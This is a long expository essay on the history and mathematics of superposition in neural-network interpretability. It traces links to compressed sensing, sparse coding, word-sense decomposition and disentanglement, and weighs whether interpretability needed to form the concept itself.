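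Some neuroscientists think that each brain area computes with sparse activity, then compresses the results to send them to other areas along a limited number of fibres. Elhage and colleagues found that artificial networks could compute absolute values while the features were still in superposition. They therefore suggest that a brain area might not have to unpack the compressed signal fully before using it.

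Testing any of this in a brain would require estimating both the features and how often they co-occur. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* leaves open whether recorded brain activity is well described as a sum of sparse features, and whether sparse autoencoders trained on such recordings could find those features.

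## What mathematics and machine learning already had

Elhage and colleagues described superposition as very closely related to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, and traced the word's use for neural networks to research on word embeddings. Much of the theory of overlapping directions therefore existed before anyone applied it to polysemantic neurons.

### Recovering a sparse list

Compressed sensing is the study of how few measurements are enough to reconstruct a signal, such as a medical scan. The signal is a list of n numbers, and each measurement is a weighted sum of them. Recovering an arbitrary list takes n measurements, but if only a few of the numbers are nonzero, it takes far fewer.

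The easiest case is k = 1. Suppose a list of 1,000 numbers has a single nonzero entry, a 3 in position 420. One measurement adds up all the entries and gives 3. Another multiplies each entry by its position before adding, and gives 1,260. Dividing 1,260 by 3 gives the position, 420, so two measurements recover the whole list.

This trick fails if there are two nonzero entries, but random weights work much more generally. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, proved that a small number of random measurements can recover a sparse signal very accurately. The standard result, to which Donoho and others also contributed, is that about k log(n/k) measurements are enough for a signal with k nonzero entries among n. For ten nonzero entries among a million, that is 10 × ln(100,000), or about 115. The formula omits a constant factor, but even a few hundred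 measurements are far fewer than a million.

Many different lists fit the same measurements, so the decoder needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule, called basis pursuit, picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In the earlier example of three colours in a plane, red at 1 and green at 0.2 gave the point (0.9, 0.17), and the ReLU decoder missed the green. If no colour can be negative, the lists that fit this point have red at 1 + t, green at 0.2 + t and blue at t, where t is zero or more. They add up to 1.2 + 3t, which is smallest when t is zero, so this rule recovers both colours exactly. (If negative values were possible, the rule would wrongly choose red at 0.8 and blue at −0.2, because two measurements are too few for the general method.)

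### A much weaker decoder

A layer's activations are weighted sums of its features' values, just like the measurements in compressed sensing. As *compressed sensing when sparsity meets sampling* explains, the encoder in compressed sensing is linear and takes little computation, while the decoder that recovers the values is nonlinear and takes a lot. The next layer of a network can't do that much computation, because it can only take weighted sums and apply a simple function.

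Results from compressed sensing therefore give an upper limit on superposition. If no algorithm can recover the features from a layer, the next layer can't either, but an algorithm may be able to recover features that the next layer can't.

This limit can be much lower than the exponential numbers often mentioned, which assume that k stays fixed as n grows. In the toy models, each feature is present with a fixed probability p, so doubling the number of features also doubles the number present at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension, which is about 22 if each feature is present on 1% of inputs and about 145 if it is present on 0.1%.

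### Learning the directions as well

In compressed sensing, the decoder is given the weights used in each measurement. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, addresses the harder problem of finding the directions as well, the problem researchers face in a trained network.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to small patches of photographs of natural scenes. The directions it learned looked like short edges at various angles, similar to the patterns many cells in the visual cortex respond to.

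Sparsity makes it possible to find the directions. If only one colour were ever present at a time, the points in the colour plane would lie on three rays from the origin, and a graph would show their directions. With all three usually present in random amounts, the points would fill the plane and the rays would disappear. Classic algorithms alternate between holding the directions fixed while looking for the few values that best rebuild each point, and holding the values fixed while adjusting the directions.

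Interpretability researchers use this method in the opposite way from most neuroscientists. As Elhage and colleagues note, neuroscientists tend to think of neurons as the sparse code for something dense, such as an image. If a layer is in superposition, its neurons are the dense data, and researchers have to find the sparse code.

### The senses of "tie"

A word embedding normally has one vector for each word, however many meanings the word has. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that its separate senses would have had:

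v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

Here tie₁ might mean the article of clothing and tie₂ a drawn match. They described the senses as being in "linear superposition", and Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier use of the term for features in neural networks.

Arora and colleagues explain the sum with a simple model of text, in which the topic changes slowly and words close to the current topic are more likely to appear. In this model, you can calculate a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it and applying a fixed linear transformation. If 70% of the uses of "tie" are about clothing and 30% are about sports matches, the surrounding words come from the two kinds of text in the same proportions. The vector for "tie" is then 0.7 times the clothing vector plus 0.3 times the sports vector.

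To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained the embedding and compared the new vectors with the predicted sums. With ten merged pairs, the cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

Any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its parts. Arora and colleagues therefore applied sparse coding to the whole vocabulary at once. They used 300-dimensional vectors and learned about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, representing each word with at most five of them. The atoms for "tie" were close to words like "trousers", "league", "goalless" and "cables", and also to "soprano", which seems to be a mistake.

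In another test, the algorithm had to pick out the true senses of 200 ambiguous words from lists of 20 candidates. It found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its choices were correct. Graduate students who weren't native English speakers performed similarly. Separate runs with different random starts found largely the same atoms, which gave some support to the choice of 2,000.

Of the two main findings, the one about atoms is much closer to the later concept of superposition, because there are far more atoms than dimensions and each word uses only a few. The senses of "tie" mix because they share a word, and they would mix even if there were unlimited dimensions and the sense vectors were orthogonal. Neither finding addresses why some neurons are pure and others are mixed, because a word embedding has no privileged basis.

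### Dictionaries for deeper networks

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) used sparse coding to turn word vectors into longer, sparser ones, citing Olshausen and Field among others. In a test with human judges, the new vectors were easier to interpret than the originals.

In 2016, Goh extended the approach to deeper networks in *Decoding The Thought Vector*. In the section "Ideas in Sparse Superposition", Goh proposes that a network's internal vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions. Goh cites results on sparse recovery to argue that there can be many more of these directions than dimensions. Using sparse coding, Goh found directions for lighting, sunglasses and facial hair in a network trained to compress and rebuild photographs of faces.

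Goh also studied a network that writes captions. Its caption for a photograph of a keyboard and some Lego figures mentioned only computer equipment. The network's vector for the photograph contained one direction for keyboards and another for skateboarders, apparently because the network mistook the figures for skateboarders. Information about the figures had therefore reached the vector, but the part of the network that wrote the caption left it out. This is an early example of using a learned dictionary to investigate a network's mistake.

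Goh was unsure why this structure existed, and ended the essay by asking whether it comes from the data or from the network's design, and how the network reads it. "Toy Models of Superposition" later addressed similar questions by varying how sparse the features were and comparing networks with and without ReLU.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues applied sparse coding to the language model BERT. They noted that BERT's individual dimensions weren't meaningful, and proposed that each activation vector is a "sparse linear superposition" of directions they called transformer factors. They learned a single dictionary for all the layers, which let them follow a factor through the network.

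At the input, one factor responded to "left" in any sense, including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By the fourth layer, its strongest responses were all to the verb meaning "departed". Yun and colleagues used the strength of this factor's response alone to predict whether "left" was a verb in human-labelled text. The predictions scored 96.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall, slightly above the 96.3% of a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. Other factors responded to runs of adjectives and to measurements with a conversion in brackets.

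Researchers also knew some of sparse coding's weaknesses. *Word Equations* (2020), which describes each word as a sparse combination of other words, warns that the method adds a lot of error and can give very different codes to similar vectors. Sparse autoencoders later had comparable problems with reconstruction and stability.

### Disentanglement

Research on disentanglement began with a different aim. In an influential position paper on representation learning, Bengio and colleagues argued that a good representation should separate the factors that explain the data. For photographs of faces, these might be the angle of the head, the lighting and the person's gender. Researchers then tried to train image generators in which each internal dimension controlled one such factor. Early work often relied on factors people had chosen in advance, and methods that could find factors without labels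 began to appear around 2016.

Superposition and disentanglement both concern features that share dimensions, and critics have called superposition a new name for an old problem. Elhage and colleagues see two main differences. The generators used in disentanglement research start with no special dimensions, so disentanglement has to make the dimensions meaningful. Neurons usually have a privileged basis already, and many respond cleanly to one feature, so polysemantic neurons are an anomaly that needs explaining.

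Disentanglement research also often assumes that a few important factors explain most of the data. Lighting and head angle fit this assumption because they affect every photograph, while eye patches, tiaras and face paint are each too rare to matter much on average. But there may be thousands of these rare features, and together they may matter a great deal. A generator with ten dimensions can't represent them all if each dimension is supposed to control one factor.

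Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult. Some generators also require their internal values to follow a bell curve. The values of a single sparse feature, which are usually zero, are far from a bell curve, but the sum of many such features comes close. The requirement might therefore lead these generators to mix features. The idea is plausible, but Elhage and colleagues hadn't tested it in any generator.

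### Reading with a weighted sum

None of these older fields had established how many features a layer can hold if the next layer has to read them with weighted sums. The proof by Garg and colleagues shows why, in that case, the width needed grows nearly as fast as k².

Suppose k features are active, each with a value of at most 1, and every reading must be within ε of the true value. In the worst case, the errors from the other active features all have the same sign, so each overlap must be below about ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m must be at least about k²/ε². Keeping every overlap among n features below the limit adds a factor of log n.

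For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, the random construction in the proof needs about 22,000 dimensions when ten features are active and about 88,000 when twenty are. The estimate for basis pursuit, without its constant factor, rises only from 115 to 216.

No arrangement of the features can avoid this growth. If the layer is too narrow, any sufficiently large group of features must include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. There are then so many of these pairs that at least one feature gets this much interference from each of 2k others. For at least k of those others, the interference has the same sign, so an input with exactly k such features active shifts the first feature's reading by more than ε.

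Adding a bias and ReLU can't make the required width grow substantially more slowly with k. ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates inputs that have a feature from inputs that don't, a threshold on the weighted sum could separate them too. ReLU did make the recovered values much more accurate when two features shared one number.

For typical inputs, however, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that a width proportional to k is enough, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. With a million random directions in only 2,000 dimensions, a random set of ten active features would almost never cause an error of more than 0.5 in any reading. But the paper points out that reasoning may depend on unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July". A network that is reliable only on familiar combinations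 might fail on these.

Garg and colleagues also correct the common claim that feature directions must be nearly orthogonal. A layer stores each feature along one direction, and a later layer reads it along another, called the probe. Each probe must be nearly orthogonal to the directions that store the other features, but these storage directions can be close to one another. A sparse autoencoder's directions for reading features can therefore differ from its directions for rebuilding without either set being wrong.

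### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to calculate new features from the ones it has stored. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the early toy models did little of this. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a harder task, in which a layer receives n features, each present or absent, and has to calculate whether both features in each pair are present.

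The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair of features. Each neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons, all of them monosemantic. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random group of features, so it activates when at least two of them are present. To check one pair, a decoder averages all the neurons connected to both features.

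For example, suppose ten neurons are each connected to both "red" and "circle". If only these two features are present, all ten activations are 1, so their average is 1. If "red" and "striped" are present instead, a neuron in this group activates only if it is also connected to "striped". If one of the ten is, the average is 0.1, which is close enough to zero. Each neuron helps check many pairs, so it looks polysemantic, but here sharing neurons reduces the number needed for the calculation itself.

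With a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as about n^(2/3), even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. This rate ignores logarithmic factors. In the proof for inputs that each have their own neuron, one such factor is the eighth power of log n, which is over five million for 1,000 features. The result therefore describes how the number of neurons grows, but not how many neurons a network of realistic size would save.

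Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains the answer for every pair, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Training might therefore find such solutions easily. But a later layer still has to learn to extract the answers, and the theorem doesn't show that it would.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features requires a much larger network than storing them. Suppose a network has to check a list of a million chosen pairs of a million features. There are about 500 billion possible pairs, so specifying each pair takes about 39 bits and specifying the list takes about 39 million. The weights have to hold this information, because networks for different lists differ only in their weights. At 8 bits per weight, this takes about 4.9 million weights, the number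 of connections between two layers of 2,200 neurons each.

For this kind of task, the number of neurons therefore has to grow at least as fast as √(n log n), where n is the number of features computed. Storing n features can take as few as about log n neurons. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles the minimum for storage but multiplies the minimum for computation by about 45. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the lower bound for computation, so the number of neurons needed can't be much higher.

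These results make claims that superposition lets a layer store exponentially many features much less impressive. A layer might store that many, but the network can compute only about as many as its weights can specify. But this limit applies to networks that must be able to handle any list of pairs, and a real network might need only features that follow a simpler pattern.

It is also unclear whether training finds the solutions in the proofs. Adler and Shavit report that later work found that small networks trained in the usual way use one of their techniques, which sends inputs through shared channels to particular outputs. But *Compressed Computation* found dense circuits in its toy version of the pairs task, whereas the constructions in both proofs are sparse.

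## Did progress depend on a concept formed inside the field?

Mathematics, neuroscience and machine learning had already worked out most of the parts of superposition. Interpretability researchers may still have needed a concept of their own before they could make headway with polysemantic neurons. That is a strong claim, and it holds only if four premises are all true:

1. Researchers' work had stalled because they lacked a concept.
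2. The concepts available in other fields would not have served.
3. Interpretability researchers formed the missing concept themselves.
4. Later progress came from that concept.

### Perfect data and a missing concept

The first premise is plausible because interpretability researchers have always had plenty of data. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know every weight of a network, can repeat any experiment exactly and can change any number in the network, yet still don't understand how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the variables that matter, the features, are unseen entities that researchers have to posit, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. If they are right, recording more activations would not have explained neuron 4e:55.

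Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that even perfect data can be of little use. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a complete simulation of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, while it started up three video games.

First they removed the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist studies the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. Each of these just helps to carry out simple operations, such as addition, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

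The other methods did little better. The switching of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though those transistors had no direct part in setting it. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few components did pick out the chip's clock signal. But none of this came close to what an engineering student learns about how a processor works. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone with a strong understanding of binary encoding might find an adding circuit by looking for it specifically.

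This supports the first premise, because it shows that a missing concept can hold people up even when they can measure everything. But binary notation came from mathematics, and anyone studying the chip can borrow it, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the missing concept has to come from the field that needs it.

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that interpretability as a whole sounded a lot like the fields without a paradigm that Thomas Kuhn describes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn contrasts periods without a paradigm, when researchers struggle to be productive, with normal science, in which a community shares one. Interpretability researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed to study a network as a biologist studies an organism,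 by making claims about it that an experiment could refute.

If that diagnosis was right, the field lacked much more than an explanation of polysemantic neurons, and superposition did not provide the rest. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Stephen Casper, an MIT PhD student working on interpretability, still described the field as largely pre-paradigmatic.

Researchers also made some progress without a theory of polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues traced the circuits for curves and dogs' heads without one. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a natural language processing community that had published analyses of the insides of neural models since at least 2016 and had its own popular workshop by 2018. Some of its members studied single neurons, but many used probes or attention maps (which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier word), and polysemantic neurons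 are not a major obstacle to methods that read a whole layer at once.

So the first premise is true of one programme, the attempt to read a network neuron by neuron and weight by weight, but not of interpretability in general. Polysemantic neurons threatened that programme directly, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) offered almost no guidance on which other directions to read.

### Entanglement under another name

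Casper also published the best-known attack on the second premise in 2023. Casper argued that the AI safety community's work on polysemanticity and superposition was less novel than it seemed, because other machine learning researchers had long studied the same problem under the name "entanglement". Bengio and colleagues had used the term in 2012, and a large literature on disentanglement followed. Another group had worked on separating concepts within a layer, which they called "semantic bottlenecking".

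Olah and colleagues had acknowledged the connection in 2020, but only in passing. They wrote that resolving polysemantic neurons was essentially the problem that disentanglement research studied, but that this research mostly dealt with known features inside generative models. Casper agreed that most of it did, but didn't see why that mattered. A generative model's image encoder can also supply features to a classifier, so a tangled encoder is a problem for classifiers too.

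Casper's main complaint was that, with two groups working on one problem in two vocabularies, newcomers who learned one would not find the work in the other. In the discussion that followed, Casper, posting as scasper, wrote that the community's work on superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity". Casper had helped write a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections on different kinds of method, and judged that work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four.

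Casper's most useful example is the softmax linear unit, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. It replaces the usual nonlinear function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strongly active neuron suppresses the others and fewer neurons are polysemantic. Disentanglement researchers had already used competition between neurons for this purpose, and AlexNet contained a form of it in 2012. According to Casper, the Anthropic paper barely discussed this earlier work and made the technique look newer than it was.

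One reader replied that research groups often have different names for the same idea, and that their slightly different perspectives can be useful. The reader also said that, with hindsight, one can find a neglected precursor for almost any paper, and asked whether any older paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's papers and reported similar experiments. Casper didn't name one, but answered that the isolation was needless and that Casper had found the two vocabularies confusing. Casper added that disentanglement research had produced valuable methods for building interpretable networks, while the safety community had not.

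Another reader defended reinvention, arguing that restating what people already know can reveal consequences they had missed, and that working out a result teaches more than being told it. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but saw no sign that it had been in this case.

The first reader's question is the right test of the second premise, which is about whether the older concept could have explained polysemantic neurons. Casper makes a good case that the two groups shared a goal and some remedies, and that ignorance of the older work did harm. But "entangled" only describes polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues see mixed neurons as an anomaly because so many others are clean. Anyone who calls 4e:55 entangled still has to explain why the curve detectors in the same network are not.

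This answer has a weakness, because polysemantic neurons were an anomaly only to people who expected each neuron to represent one thing. Those people had spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1 and had found many neurons they could understand, so the problem was real but specific to their research.

### Whether the field needed its own word

In *We Can't Understand AI using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that we need new words because people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words often can't describe what a model has learned. In chess, for example, researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One of the words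 let them control the length of the model's responses.

They write about words that people share with machines, so their argument applies only by analogy to the terms researchers use with each other. But they reasonably suggest that any new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. "Superposition" meets this standard well. It is more specific than "entangled", which also covers a layer where a rotation would separate the features. "Superposition" excludes that case, at least when it means more features than dimensions.

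Hewitt and colleagues also think that a new term helps keep people from assuming they already understand something. When OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in 2017, the name suggested that the network had the human notion of sentiment, which it probably didn't. A new term would have reminded people to check. This argument applies less well to superposition, because neither of the field's two terms was new.

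When researchers adopt a new label, people who search for the old word won't find the new work. Casper was right about that, though Hewitt and colleagues don't have to consider this problem. It seems to have eased since 2023, because the vocabularies have begun to merge. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) discusses both polysemanticity and superposition under the heading "feature disentanglement". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses "disentanglement" for the process of turning polysemantic signals into monosemantic ones.

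The merger has blurred some distinctions that the newer words helped to make. One caption in *Unboxing the Black Box* pairs orthogonal feature directions with "no polysemanticity" and overlapping directions with polysemanticity. But orthogonal directions can be misaligned with the neurons, as they are in the rotated layer, where every neuron is polysemantic.

Besides disentanglement, researchers could also draw on sparse coding, which is much closer to superposition. Some used it unchanged to find features in a layer, but it doesn't explain why training would give one feature its own neuron and make others share. So the second premise is true only if the aim was to explain polysemantic neurons, rather than to separate the features in them.

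### Word, idea, demonstration and explanation

Four things could have been new in interpretability's version of superposition, and they are easy to confuse in arguments about credit.

Arora and colleagues had already used the word "superposition" in 2016, and Cheung and colleagues had used it for something else, storing several complete models in one set of weights.

The idea was also not new, as the people most associated with it have said. Elhage and colleagues write that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea". Templeton and colleagues call it a subtype of distributed representation, and say it is arguably "just taking these ideas seriously in the context of neural representations". "These ideas" are those of compressed sensing and a related branch of mathematics.

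The demonstration appears to have been new, since Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown superposition of features in a neural network. Earlier researchers had usefully described a network's vectors as sums of many sparse directions, but that might have been only a convenient description. The toy models settled the question for small networks because their true features were known.

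The use of superposition to explain polysemantic neurons also seems to have been new. Elhage and colleagues describe two parallel lines of work. One started with word embeddings and moved on to other kinds of vector. In the other, researchers looked at single neurons, found that some responded to unrelated things, and supposed that the rest of the layer must determine which thing was present. This second line became the superposition hypothesis in 2020.

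The two lines were connected, though. Gabriel Goh, who had written about "sparse superposition" in 2016, was a co-author of the 2020 paper. In its acknowledgements, the team thanked Bruno Olshausen, a founder of sparse coding, for comments and support. Chris Olah had also presented the ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience and at MILA, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. These links don't show who suggested what to whom, but it seems unlikely that the team arrived at the idea without outside help.

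### Where the field begins

The third premise also depends on what counts as inside the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in current use. The strictest covers only research that identifies the causal mechanisms inside a model, and a looser one covers any research on a model's internals. The other two depend on who does the research, with one covering any work from a particular community and the other covering all interpretability research.

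If the field is only the mechanistic interpretability community, it got the word "superposition" and the idea from elsewhere. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", first using it publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most for a classification. Arora and colleagues were not part of that community. But if the field includes all research on a model's internals, their work breaking word vectors into "atoms of discourse" was already interpretability, and the field had the word and much of the idea in 2016. Under either definition, the demonstration of superposition and the explanation of polysemantic neurons came from inside the field.

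Saphra and Wiegreffe's history also explains why the question of credit became so heated. They argue that the study of circuits was new and important within computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. When circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered an area where people already had similar goals and methods. Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they were worried about the dangers of AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, where many established researchers never saw their work. Reading lists in popular beginners' guides often began with work from 2021 or 2022.

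The established researchers were annoyed. Jacob Andreas joked on social media about the time of the year "when we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper had ignored about five years of closely related research. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the older community had long been interested in sparse coding, and cite a series of papers beginning in 2018.

They do see one difference in focus. Both communities found neurons that respond to several things, but the newer one was particularly interested in resolving the problem. What was new in its work fits this account. The newcomers borrowed a good deal, sometimes without knowing it, but they cared much more than anyone else about why a neuron would be polysemantic.

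### What the concept led to

The sparse autoencoder is one obvious piece of evidence for the fourth premise. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) present its history as a model for the field. In their account, researchers began with a hypothesis about how networks represent features, confirmed it in a toy setting and then scaled it up into a practical tool. Templeton and colleagues similarly say that the toy models and the growing trouble with polysemantic neurons in language models created a lot of interest in superposition.

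This is a fair description of what happened at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the tool depended on the concept. Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, learned a dictionary of directions for BERT in 2021, a year before the toy models. They started from sparse coding and didn't need a theory about neurons. Superposition probably mattered more as motivation, since it gave a safety-minded company a reason to train dictionaries with millions of latents on a commercial model. Without it, the same method might have spread more slowly, or someone else might have scaled it up anyway.

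Casper told Filan in 2023 that researchers had been hoping for basic scientific insights into networks since about 2017, but that Casper had seen no particularly remarkable progress of that kind. The advances Casper found useful came from other parts of machine learning. In 2017, for example, the small patches that people added to images to fool a classifier looked like strange patterns with little meaning. As image generators improved, researchers used them to make recognisable patches, which gave a much clearer idea of what misled the classifier.

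That interview came before most of the work on sparse autoencoders in large models, so it can't settle the question. Researchers later found many interpretable directions and some practical uses, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic then both moved their main effort elsewhere. If progress means useful tools, the fourth premise looks fairly weak. It looks better if explanation counts as progress in its own right, because before 2022 nobody could explain why the same network would have both pure and mixed neurons, and afterwards there was at least a worked-out answer for small networks.

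Greenspan and colleagues want to repeat the route from theory to toy model to tool, this time with a theory from physics. They propose renormalisation, a set of techniques for describing a system at a coarser scale while discarding the fine details that no longer matter. They think it could explain why a larger dictionary splits a latent for scientists into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. On this view, superposition was fruitful because people tested it in a simple setting before relying on it, and whether it came from inside the field mattered much less.

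### Motifs and causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have also openly borrowed concepts from other fields, and some of these have proved useful. If borrowed concepts work as well as the field's own, there is less reason to think that progress depends on forming new ones.

The idea of circuit motifs came from systems biology, where a motif is a small pattern of connections that appears repeatedly in a large network, such as a network of genes that regulate one another. Understanding the pattern once helps a biologist wherever it recurs. Nick Cammarata brought the idea to the InceptionV1 team, which used it for patterns such as the joining of left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads. Superposition, supposedly a concept formed inside the field, first appeared on the team's list of motifs as an example of this borrowed idea.

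The concept of a motif led the researchers to look for recurring patterns, but it couldn't predict which patterns they would find or explain why a network would use them. Jonas and Kording warn against stopping once such patterns are found. An earlier study had searched part of the chip they examined for repeated patterns of connection and sorted its transistors into several "types", though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The sorting did little to explain how the chip computes.

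Causal abstraction, which comes from research on causality, has a better record. It counts a simple description of a complicated system as faithful, roughly, if changing a part of the description has the same effect as changing the matching part of the system. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies that group's activations from the second run into the first. If the description is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

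The borrowed theory came with precise definitions, and researchers could apply it to neural networks almost unchanged. Researchers have also disputed who deserves credit for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that one popular guide traced the copying of activations between runs to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. When a reader of Casper's post complained that the developers of causal scrubbing, a related method, had not engaged with this work, one developer replied that they had known it well, thought their method was importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.

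These cases suggest that a borrowed concept works well when the need is general. Every science has to test whether its simplified descriptions are faithful, so a theory of causality can serve interpretability as well as any other field. A question about what trained networks contain, and why, is more likely to need a concept developed within the field. But two examples can't establish a rule, and sparse coding is a partial exception. It came from signal processing and neuroscience, yet it implies something fairly specific about what activations look like.

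### Imported parts and an internal problem

The concept was probably partly borrowed and partly invented. Directions that overlap slightly, sparse features and a nonlinear decoder all came from outside interpretability. Interpretability researchers combined them to solve a problem that arose in their own field, which was to explain why neurons like 4e:55 exist next to neurons that respond only to curves. People in other fields had no reason to combine them in quite this way, because they either chose the vectors themselves or didn't expect single units to mean anything.

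This position includes claims about history that documents could refute, though it can seem too easy to defend because almost every new concept in science reuses older parts.

The claim that progress depended on a concept formed inside interpretability would be wrong about this problem if someone outside the field had already asked why some units respond to one feature and others to several, and had answered that common and important features get their own units while rare ones share. Such a paper is most likely to be in neuroscience, where people have argued for decades about whether single cells represent single things. Elhage and colleagues had not seen anyone in that literature treat the co-occurrence of features as central, but one group's reading is weak evidence about such a large field.

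The claim that the parts of the concept came from outside the field would be wrong if notes or drafts showed that the InceptionV1 team worked out the geometry itself and noticed the older mathematics only later. That seems unlikely, given Goh's earlier essay. The 2020 paper also mentions in a note, as a known fact, that a high-dimensional space has room for many almost orthogonal directions.

A third discovery would change the value of this history, though not the events themselves. If Cammarata is right that nothing later in InceptionV1 recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, then the team formed the concept by misreading its main example. That would not be unusual, and the toy models would still be correct. But mixed neurons in large networks would need another explanation, and the part of the concept most fairly credited to the field would be wrong.
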